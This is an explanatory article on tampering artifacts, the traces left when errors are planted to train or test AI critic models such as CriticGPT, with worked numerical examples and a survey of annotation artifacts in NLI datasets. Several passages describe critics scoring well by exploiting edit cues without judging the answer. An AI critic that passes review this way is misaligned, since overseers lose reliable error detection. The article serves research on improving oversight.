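# Tampering artifacts: how planted errors can be detected without finding the error

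## How critics are trained on planted errors

A tampering artifact is a feature that an error has only because it was planted deliberately. These artifacts matter mostly for critics, which are AI models that read a task and an answer and report what is wrong with the answer. Developers often train critics on answers that a person, a program or another model has deliberately spoiled. This editing, which researchers call tampering, can leave traces, such as a line in a different style from the lines around it. A critic might then score well by responding to the traces, without learning to judge the answer.

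### What a critic is for

Developers tune chatbots and coding assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that as ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the trainers comparing its answers to spot.

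A critic makes human evaluators' work easier if checking a complaint takes less effort than coming up with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) relied on that assumption in an early OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw the models' suggestions found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

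That count of accepted complaints did not separate fair complaints about poor summaries from misleading complaints about good ones, and assisted readers, who each saw eight machine-written suggestions, might have accepted some bad ones. So Saunders and colleagues had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and also write down the criticism they had in mind. Other readers found the intended criticism 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The main reason for planting a flaw is that whoever plants it knows what a reviewer ought to find.

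### The CriticGPT pipeline

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved the deliberate flaw from the test into the training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and is now outdated. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI later deployed. They say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. Its training is still worth studying because McAleese and colleagues published the procedure step by step.

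The code came from questions and answers that OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and cut each one down to its largest block of code. A contractor then inserted a bug into that block.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that makes n lists. ChatGPT's version builds n separate empty lists in a loop. The contractor replaces the loop with a shorter expression that repeats a single empty list n times. The two results look identical when printed, but Python repeats the reference instead of copying the list, so all n entries in the tampered version refer to the same object. If a caller asks for three lists and appends a 5 to the first, the 5 appears only in that list with the original function but in all three with the tampered one.

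The contractor next writes an explanation of the bug as if they had found it in code review: the expression creates multiple references to the same list, so a change made through one reference appears in all of them. The contractor judges critiques against this description, which is called the reference bug.

Four critiques of the tampered code then appear side by side. Three come from language models, and the fourth is a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own description. In the illustration, one critique objects only that the function's name is not very descriptive, while others quote the faulty expression. The contractor scores each critique from 1 to 7 on a form with these questions:

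- Does it point out the reference bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, relative to the others?

Contractors tended to overrate their own gold critiques, as independent re-rating showed, though occasionally they preferred a model's.

The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic writes a critique, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring critiques more likely. Because the reward model predicts overall quality, the planted bug affects the critic only to the extent that catching it changed how contractors ranked the whole critique.

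McAleese and colleagues mixed some untouched answers, with no reference bug, into the training data. They describe the tampered data as the large majority, but the token totals and average lengths they report imply roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 untouched ones, a narrower margin than that description suggests.

### Why not use the mistakes ChatGPT already made?

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks where no program can compute the right reward, and they give four reasons against training on unmodified answers alone. Preferences between critiques depend partly on style, so they can make a critic look better than it is. Contractors may be unable to verify an obscure claim in a critique. They may also not notice that a critique missed an important problem, because they would have to find the problem themselves. And many answers contain no severe error,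 which makes comparisons of their critiques less useful for training. Tampering ensures that each answer contains an error the contractor already knows about.

The ratings partly support this. Contractors agreed with one another more about whether a critique had caught the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques also agreed more often when the code came with a reference bug. Critics trained without any tampered data did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. However, this last result comes from automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and the team only suspects that noisier ratings caused it by making the reward model worse.

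Newer projects still use planted errors but replace the contractors. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use reinforcement learning to train small code models on short Python functions. Half the functions are correct, and the other half differ from a correct one in one place and fail a hidden test. A model that calls a function buggy has to supply an input that makes the function fail, and a program checks that input, so no human ranking is needed.

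*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) uses planted flaws only for evaluation. A language model plans a methodological flaw and writes it into a proposal for a machine learning experiment, typically changing about 2% of the text. The models under test have to pick the sounder of the original and altered proposals. They never see the written description of the flaw. In an audit of some of the answers, another model uses that description as a reference bug to judge whether the stated reasons identify the planted flaw.

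### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of flawed outputs that a critic flags. Planted errors make it easy to measure because someone knows which outputs are flawed and how. Planted errors alone are not enough to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the critic flags. For instance, the benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) consists of ten published psychology papers with ten inserted errors each. It measures hits and misses but not false positives, because an AI reviewer's objection to some other passage may be spurious or may identify a real fault in the original paper.

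A critic that flags everything has perfect recall, so an evaluation must also measure how often it rejects correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module, and the models saw one module at a time. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. GPT-4.1 had higher recall, but an engineer would soon stop reading its reports because of the false alarms.

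Training can push a model into this state. Bottman and Oblomkov varied the reward for a proven bug relative to the reward for a verdict of "correct". When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times the reward for "correct", their two models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

CriticGPT's output was a list of comments, so the trade-off took a slightly different form. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the planted bug, and also more likely to include nitpicks and invented problems. They handled this with a search at the time of writing. The system generated 28 critiques for an answer and chose the one with the highest value of

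reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

A larger length modifier increases recall but also produces more spurious criticisms. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each one.

Precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, depends on how common errors are as well as on the critic. Suppose a critic has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If half of all outputs are flawed, 90% of its flags are right, but if one output in twenty is flawed, just under a third are. A critic will therefore look more precise on a training set full of planted errors than it will be in ordinary work, even if planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. Trębacz and colleagues chose lower recall for their deployed reviewer for a related reason. They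 consider a finding worth showing only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They accept oversensitivity in the automated checks they use while training a code-writing model.

### Planted errors and natural errors

A natural error is one that a model made while trying to answer correctly. McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on both planted and natural errors. The planted errors, called Human Inserted Bugs, were in tampered answers that they had held out of training. The natural errors, called Human Detected Bugs, came from the ordinary labelling of ChatGPT's answers, in cases where a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

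Contractors had more trouble with the inserted bugs than with the detected ones. They spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each example, but raters judged their critiques comprehensive less often on the inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

The comparison is biased, as the researchers acknowledge, because a person had already caught every one of the detected bugs. The set leaves out natural errors that every rater overlooked, which are the ones people most need a critic to find. Newer evidence suggests how much this could matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected real bugs from software projects and asked AI reviewers to find them in the code changes that had introduced them. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in, and 64.2% of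 those that people discovered only afterwards. The two groups of bugs may differ in other ways, but the gap is in the expected direction.

Elsewhere, planted errors have been easier to catch than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 circuit designs. Code-writing models produced the natural bugs, and a program planted the others by changing one operator at a time. Pooled over all twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud tentatively suggests that this is because a swapped operator is one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right.

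*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Its fixed-rule checks withheld every planted error of the kind they cover, and its model-based checks withheld 70–90%. The system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model itself produced. The planted-error rates somewhat overstate how well the system detects errors, since it already withheld a third or more of the same answers before the errors were planted.

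Models that plant errors often plant crude ones. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes examples of bugs that a model inserted into mathematical solutions. These tend to be confusions of variables or basic properties, simpler than the mistakes that come up in real problem-solving. The first errors planted for the psychology benchmark were so basic that current models found them easily, and making good ones required deleting text as well as altering it. CriticGPT's contractors, by contrast, were told to write bugs that an existing critic would miss at least some of the time, which probably explains much of their bugs' difficulty.

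Difficulty is only one way for planted and natural errors to differ, and the easiest to measure. McAleese and colleagues concede that their inserted bugs are "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". They did train classifiers to check that tampering was not trivially detectable, and CriticGPT also did well on Human Detected Bugs. Still, it is unclear whether a critic that scores well on planted errors has learned to find errors or to recognise edited text. In the list example, a critic that quotes the repeated list and explains the fault may have learned how Python handles references. Or it may have learned to look for lines that don't quite fit the surrounding code, and then easily explained the fault once it looked there. The contractor would rank the two critiques alike, and the critic would earn the same reward for both.

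## What makes a cue an artifact

A critic that looks for lines that don't fit the surrounding code may be following a trace of tampering, or it may have picked up a sensible reviewing habit. To tell which, one has to know how often the cue (the feature the critic responds to) appears in three groups of outputs:

- P(cue | planted error), the share of outputs with a planted error that show the cue
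- P(cue | natural error), the share of outputs with a natural error that show it
- P(cue | correct), the share of correct outputs that show it

A cue is a tampering artifact if it meets three conditions:

1. It predicts the "flawed" label in the training data, so P(cue | planted error) is well above P(cue | correct).
2. It does so because of how someone inserted the errors.
3. It does not predict flaws in the outputs the critic will later review, so P(cue | natural error) is about the same as P(cue | correct).

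This definition adapts a more general one from *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data because of how people collected the examples, but would not correlate with it in an ideal sample of the real task.

The condition about cause excludes correlations that fail for other reasons. Many signs of trouble that a critic learns from Python no longer apply when it is used on Verilog, but tampering isn't the reason. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar distinction with bird photographs. Waterbirds tend to appear against water in nature, so background and species are correlated before anyone builds a dataset. If a signature appears on photographs of one type of bird, the dataset itself introduced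 that correlation.

"How someone inserted the errors" has to include the choice of which outputs to tamper with. In CriticGPT's training data, the tampered answers averaged 396 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the untouched ones 313. Inserting a bug might lengthen an answer a little, but the questions for the tampered answers were also longer, at 110 tokens against 92, and the contractors edited only the answers. At least part of the difference in answer length must therefore come from which tasks ended up in which group. Length predicts tampering in this data, but it is unclear whether it is an artifact, because longer programs have more places for a mistake and length may also predict natural errors. McAleese and colleagues do not report whether their critic used length.

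An artifact is a property of a collection of examples, each of which can be sound. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes artifacts that skewed datasets of sentence pairs without making any particular example incorrect. Likewise, the repeated-list bug in the CriticGPT illustration is a real bug, even if other cues mark the line it is on.

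### A worked example

In an invented example, someone has tampered with half the outputs in a training set, and the other half are correct. The cue is a change in spacing that appears in 80% of the tampered outputs and 5% of the correct ones. A rule that uses only this cue, flagging every output that has it, correctly classifies 80% of the tampered outputs and 95% of the correct ones, so its accuracy is 87.5%.

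Nobody has edited the outputs with natural errors, so the spacing change is as rare in them as in correct outputs, at 5%. The rule's recall on natural errors therefore equals its false alarm rate, and a flagged output is exactly as likely to be flawed as one picked at random.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the cue should multiply the odds that an output is flawed by the ratio of the cue's frequency in flawed outputs to its frequency in correct ones. This ratio is 80/5, or 16, in the training data, but 5/5, or 1, on natural errors.

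A real critic would have some skill as well. Suppose it truly finds 40% of errors by reading the code, whether planted or natural, and never flags a correct output on that basis. It also flags anything with the spacing change, and the two abilities are independent. It then misses an error only if its reading fails and the cue is absent:

recall = 1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − P(cue | error))

For planted errors this gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 88%, and for natural errors 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 43%.

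| Critic | Planted errors flagged | Natural errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Skill only | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Skill and cue | 88% | 43% | 5% |

The cue more than doubles the critic's score on planted errors and adds three points on natural ones. Those three points are luck, because the critic flags those outputs for a reason unrelated to their errors. The false alarms the cue causes are a bigger problem. If one output in twenty is flawed, they outnumber the correct flags by more than two to one.

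The cue also hides much of the critic's progress from anyone who tracks only planted errors. If the critic's skill rises from 40% to 50%, its recall on natural errors rises from 43% to 52.5%, but its recall on planted errors rises only from 88% to 90%.

### From a cue in the data to a worse critic

People often confuse four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that a cue is present, that it is strong enough to exploit, that a critic relies on it, and that this reliance makes the critic worse at detecting natural errors.

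Researchers can check whether a cue is present in the data without training a critic. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as a data artifact if knowing it changes the probability of a label in the training data. It notes that the trained classifier may rely on only some of these attributes.

Whether a network exploits a cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue from the input, as well as on how reliably the cue indicates the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity. The researchers trained small neural networks on artificial data with two features, one of which indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the other feature was just as reliable but more available, the networks preferred it. With a large enough advantage in availability,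 they preferred it even when it was less reliable. The size of the effect may not carry over to large language models, but a network can evidently learn to rely on a cue that isn't the best predictor in the data. In code, for example, spacing is much easier to extract than correctness.

Whether a cue helps also depends on the critic's task. Answer length could help a model that only has to say whether an answer is flawed. It would help CriticGPT much less, because contractors checked whether its critiques described the planted bug, and length doesn't show where the bug is. A line in an unfamiliar style can reveal the bug's location, and a capable model may then be able to work out what the bug is.

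Reliance is the degree to which a critic's verdict changes when only the cue changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found such reliance in a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews mention a score, such as 8/10. When the researchers replaced each score with ten minus that score and changed nothing else, the classifier changed its answer on 34% of the test reviews. In the worked example, adding the spacing change to a correct output would raise the chance of a flag from zero to 100%.

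Some reliance on a cue can be appropriate. Hermann and colleagues measure how much a network relies on the more available feature and subtract how much an optimal classifier relies on it, since that classifier may give the feature some weight too. A pure artifact should get no weight in a review of natural errors.

*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, points out that spurious features are not always harmful and that people also rely on context. It counts a feature as harmful if the feature alone can make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. For a critic, the equivalent is a false alarm caused by the cue alone.

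A critic can also miss errors because it has learned the cue. Suppose half of all outputs are flawed and the critic weighs evidence as the invented training set warrants. Something in a function looks wrong, and that evidence alone would make the odds of a flaw four to one. But the spacing is normal, which is true of 20% of the tampered outputs and 95% of the correct ones. The odds fall to 4 × 20/95, or about 0.84 to one, and the critic passes the function. Among natural errors, 95% have normal spacing, so the critic would pass many flaws despite having some evidence of them. Its recall on natural errors could be lower than if it had never learned about spacing.

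### Unrepresentative errors

Planted errors can also prepare a critic badly if the model rarely makes them. Suppose contractors like to plant bugs such as the repeated list, which ChatGPT seldom produces. If the edit is seamless, the critic has to understand the bug to catch it, so it learns a real skill that it will rarely need. An off-by-one error is a more typical mistake for a model. But if a contractor plants one and also changes the quotation marks on that line from single to double, the critic can use the change as a cue without understanding the error. Planting more typical errors would fix the first problem, and editing more cleanly would fix the second.

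McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without its search step performed better, relative to ChatGPT, on inserted bugs than on detected ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Unrepresentative errors can cause this without any cue, because a critic rewarded mostly for catching planted bugs gets little reward for mentioning anything else.

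A critic trained on planted errors may not catch natural ones, even when the planted errors are of a typical kind. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice mistakes in step-by-step solutions. A program replaced correct steps with wrong ones, and the models learned to write "Ah! I made a mistake" right after them. To check how realistic the wrong steps were in four-digit multiplication, the researchers gave the program 10,000 attempts at each of 100 natural errors, and it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. Yet a model built on Google's gemma-3 recognised 83% of the planted errors in multiplication and only 20% of the natural ones. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 100% and 78%.

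Wu and colleagues attribute the lower recall on natural errors to a mismatch between the planted errors and the mistakes that a model makes in a particular context. They did not test for a cue, and the gap could plausibly arise without one. The program chose at random which steps to spoil, whereas natural errors are more likely at steps that are hard for the model. Those steps are probably also hard for a checker built from the same base model. So a drop in recall from planted to natural errors does not by itself show that there is an artifact.

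### Hard cases

Researchers who study language datasets don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three usages of the term. Some authors mean a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, some mean one that fails in new contexts, and some count every correlation between a single word and a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that genuine signs can also mislead. "Amazing" is a genuine sign of a positive review, but it misleads when the review is sarcastic.

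The definition of a tampering artifact combines the first two usages, so a cue must both come from the tampering and fail to predict natural errors. The definition fits poorly when a cue predicts natural errors, but less well than it predicts planted ones. In these cases, comparing the two ratios is better than insisting on a yes or no.

One such case is a comment that contradicts the code. For example, a tamperer might reverse the sort order below the comment "return the n largest items" without changing the comment. The contradiction is a trace of the edit, and it is good evidence of an error because at least one of the two must be wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) examined the history of Apache projects and found that changes that left comments inconsistent with the code were about 1.5 times as likely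 to lead to a bug-introducing change as consistent ones. The data come from people, who forget to update old comments. A model usually writes the comment and the code together, so its own errors may contradict its comments less often.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such contradictions appear in 40% of outputs with planted errors, 3% of those with natural errors and 1% of correct ones. They are then 40 times as common in flawed outputs as in correct ones during training, but only 3 times as common in use. The contradiction is legitimate evidence of an error, but its value is exaggerated about thirteenfold in the training data. If the critic goes back to the request, sees that the user wanted the largest items and reports that the function returns the smallest, it has found the error. If the user wanted the smallest items and only the comment is wrong, a critic that stops at the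 contradiction will report a bug in working code.

An absurd mistake is an easy error rather than an artifact, even though it is typical of careless tampering and rare in natural errors. P(absurd mistake | correct) is zero by definition, so the feature predicts flaws perfectly in natural outputs too, on the few occasions when it appears. Easy errors inflate recall and teach the critic little, but the critic is not wrong to flag them. When Wu and colleagues tried using language models to insert errors, the models sometimes made implausible mistakes, which are easy errors, and sometimes openly acknowledged that they were making a mistake, which is an artifact. A critic that catches an implausible mistake has at least judged the content, whereas one that responds to the admission has learned a cue that it will almost never see in ordinary work. The distinction blurs if the critic recognises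 absurdity by some surface feature, such as a word that doesn't belong in that kind of program, because that feature may also appear in correct outputs, which the critic will then flag.

High surprisal is harder to classify. Surprisal is how improbable a language model finds a piece of text, given what precedes it. An edited line may well have high surprisal because somebody else wrote it, but in code written by people, high surprisal is also evidence of a bug. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. Buggy lines were more improbable to the study's language model than other lines, and became less so once developers had fixed them. Inspecting the most improbable lines worked about as well as using two established bug-finding programs.

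Surprisal is probably weaker evidence for a critic that reviews the work of language models. Models write by choosing likely continuations, so their mistakes tend to look likely, especially to a critic from the same family. The evidence from Ray and colleagues also covers only errors that people had already found, which is the same bias as in CriticGPT's Human Detected Bugs. If people notice odd-looking lines more readily, the errors they caught will have higher surprisal than the ones they missed, and surprisal will seem more useful for finding the rest than it is.

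Finally, natural errors may share a cue with planted ones by coincidence. Contractors might like to plant bugs near the end of a function, and a code-writing model might also tend to go wrong there because it loses track of what it has already written. Position doesn't cause the error in either case. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses a comparable pair, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so changing one would not change the other, but the relationship is stable and could still be useful. Position in the function would likewise predict natural errors, so it wouldn't be an artifact, and a critic that looked harder at the last few lines would find more of those errors.

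Unlike the tide and the moonlight, the two habits in the coding example have no common cause. If the developer retrains the code-writing model and its mistakes move to the start of the function, the contractors' bugs will still be at the end. The cue then becomes an artifact, even though the critic's training data hasn't changed. P(cue | natural error) depends on which model made the errors, so developers have to measure it again whenever the critic starts reviewing a new model.

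## Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

Six years before CriticGPT, researchers found similar traces in datasets for natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral) given the premise. This premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". A hypothesis that the dogs are chasing a stick would be neutral.

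The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 such pairs. Its premises are mostly Flickr photo captions. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The later MultiNLI dataset, with about 425,000 pairs, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres. The workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, just as a contractor who plants a bug knows that the answer will be flawed.

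### Guessing the label without the premise

Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always guesses the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Test set | Always guessing the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
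|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

This is a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of the input the task requires. Its success shows that this part contains clues to the label.

To find the words responsible, the researchers ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

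PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Every count was increased by 100 so that rare words wouldn't top the list. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably substituted for specific ones such as "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses tended to add plausible details, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", and clauses giving a cause or purpose. Contradictions often contained "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

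Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw the pair about the two dogs as an example, and it includes "animals", "outdoors" and a neutral hypothesis with a purpose clause. Showing contractors a sample bug could influence the errors they plant in the same way.

Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

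Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong NLI models of the time, all trained on complete pairs. On SNLI, the models scored 85–87% overall. They scored 92–93% on the examples that fastText had classified correctly, but only 69–73% on those it had misclassified, which the researchers called "hard". On MultiNLI pairs from familiar genres, accuracy fell from 72–77% overall to 56–64% on the hard examples.

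The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop in accuracy is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much they relied on them. A model that only followed fastText's cues would have got almost none of the hard examples right. The hard examples might also be difficult for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

More capable models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the hypotheses for short phrases that occurred mostly with one label. 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They built a harder test from SNLI examples in which every such phrase pointed to the wrong label. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% on the examples where the phrases pointed to the right label and 58.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

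### How the writing was done, and who did it

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six, it did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses. For five others, people only judged pairs that a program had put together, and on three of those the network did no better than guessing the most common label. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general rule linking how a dataset was built to how well the hypothesis alone predicted the label.

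One of the datasets Poliak and colleagues tested, FrameNet Plus, comes close to tampering. To get hypotheses that did not follow from the premise, its makers replaced one word of the premise with a word that crowd workers had rejected as a paraphrase. Some of the results were ungrammatical, such as a version of "That is the way the system works" that ended in "the system creations". The hypothesis-only network scored only a few points above the baseline, 61.1% against 57.5%, but Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the sentences to see where the gain came from. Among hypotheses that did follow, 88% of those the network labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it labelled incorrectly. Among hypotheses that did not follow, the figures were 20% and 38%. The network had probably learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of a replaced word.

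A dataset can also reflect the habits of individual writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested the language model BERT on MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Telling BERT who had written each example raised its accuracy by 1.6 points on MultiNLI and 4.2 on OpenBookQA. It also gained 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that could be chance.

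BERT recognised examples by each of the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.76 to 0.91. In MultiNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which suggests that the questions had been unfamiliar rather than hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed.

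Annotator habits were therefore a smaller problem in NLI than in question answering. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because 380 people wrote MultiNLI's roughly 400,000 examples, while only 84 wrote OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions, and a few of those 84 wrote most of them. A small team of contractors planting several thousand bugs would be more like OpenBookQA. Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test examples come from different writers, and developers could apply the same rule to tamperers.

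### Language models leave stronger traces

Labels were easier to predict from hypotheses alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and asked them to write hypotheses for some of the same captions. A BERT classifier trained only on hypotheses reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's sentences, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the crowd workers'.

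The models reused phrases, and GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. That is over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote for the training set if the three labels are equally common. Many of the words that predicted a label came from the prompt. But Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking examples one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

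The models' hypotheses also shared some artifacts with those written by people. The classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on new human-written ones.

All three models are now old, and the study used a single prompt without filtering the output. Newer models with varied prompts might leave fewer artifacts, but a developer can't assume that errors planted by a language model will be free of the patterns human contractors leave.

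### What partial-input baselines can miss

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a partial-input baseline fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with two corrupted versions of SNLI. One has three copies of every example, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, because it sees each hypothesis with all three labels, but a model given the whole input can read the label off the premise.

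A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so for the other version they put a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label, but neither sentence alone gives any information about it. For example, if the premise contains the code word A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F, and neutral when it contains D.

A less extreme case occurs in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also got the last noun of the premise, so the extra word cut its errors by about 15%. Given only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the classifier predicted entailment. When it also got the word "camera", it correctly switched to contradiction. Children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it, but the word "camera" alone doesn't imply that the boy is smiling.

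Critics could encounter similar cues. Suppose a coding assistant usually names variables after words in the user's request, and contractors rename a variable throughout the function when they plant a bug. A classifier that reads only the answer would not detect anything unusual about the new name. A critic that also reads the request could learn that a variable name unrelated to the request is a sign of tampering.

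A model does not necessarily use a cue just because a partial-input baseline can. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly. They kept the hypothesis and edited the rest of the input to change the correct label. In one example, a girl in a green field walking an ox became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis about riding in a desert became true. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs got 76–90% of the edited examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. So the model did use the premise, though the artifacts may still have influenced it in some cases.

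*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists but not that models use it. In its task, which is closer to a critic's, a judge model locates the error in the record of an AI agent's work. The paper tests whether the judge relies on a cue by moving the cue and leaving the error in place.

### Training around the artifacts

If developers know that a dataset leaks its labels, they can try to stop the model from learning the leak. One method is product-of-experts training, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested on NLI and question answering. They first train a deliberately limited model, such as one that reads only telltale features, and freeze it. They then train the main model, but calculate its errors from a combined prediction. For each label,

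combined probability ∝ main model's probability × biased model's probability.

When training is over, they discard the biased model and use the main model alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the biased model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The untrained main model gives each label a third, so the combined prediction is the same as the biased model's. With the standard loss function, the push towards the right label is one minus the probability that the prediction gives it. If the right label is contradiction, the push is only 0.10, compared with 0.67 if the main model were trained alone. If the right label is entailment, the push is 0.95. Training therefore teaches the main model little about what "nobody" usually means and much more about the exceptions.

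The method has a justification in probability theory if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. In that case,

p(label | whole input) ∝ p(label | rest of input) × p(label | cue) / p(label).

The biased model supplies the term for the cue, so the main model estimates the label from everything else. Clark and colleagues usually ignored the division by p(label), partly because the labels in their NLI data were equally common.

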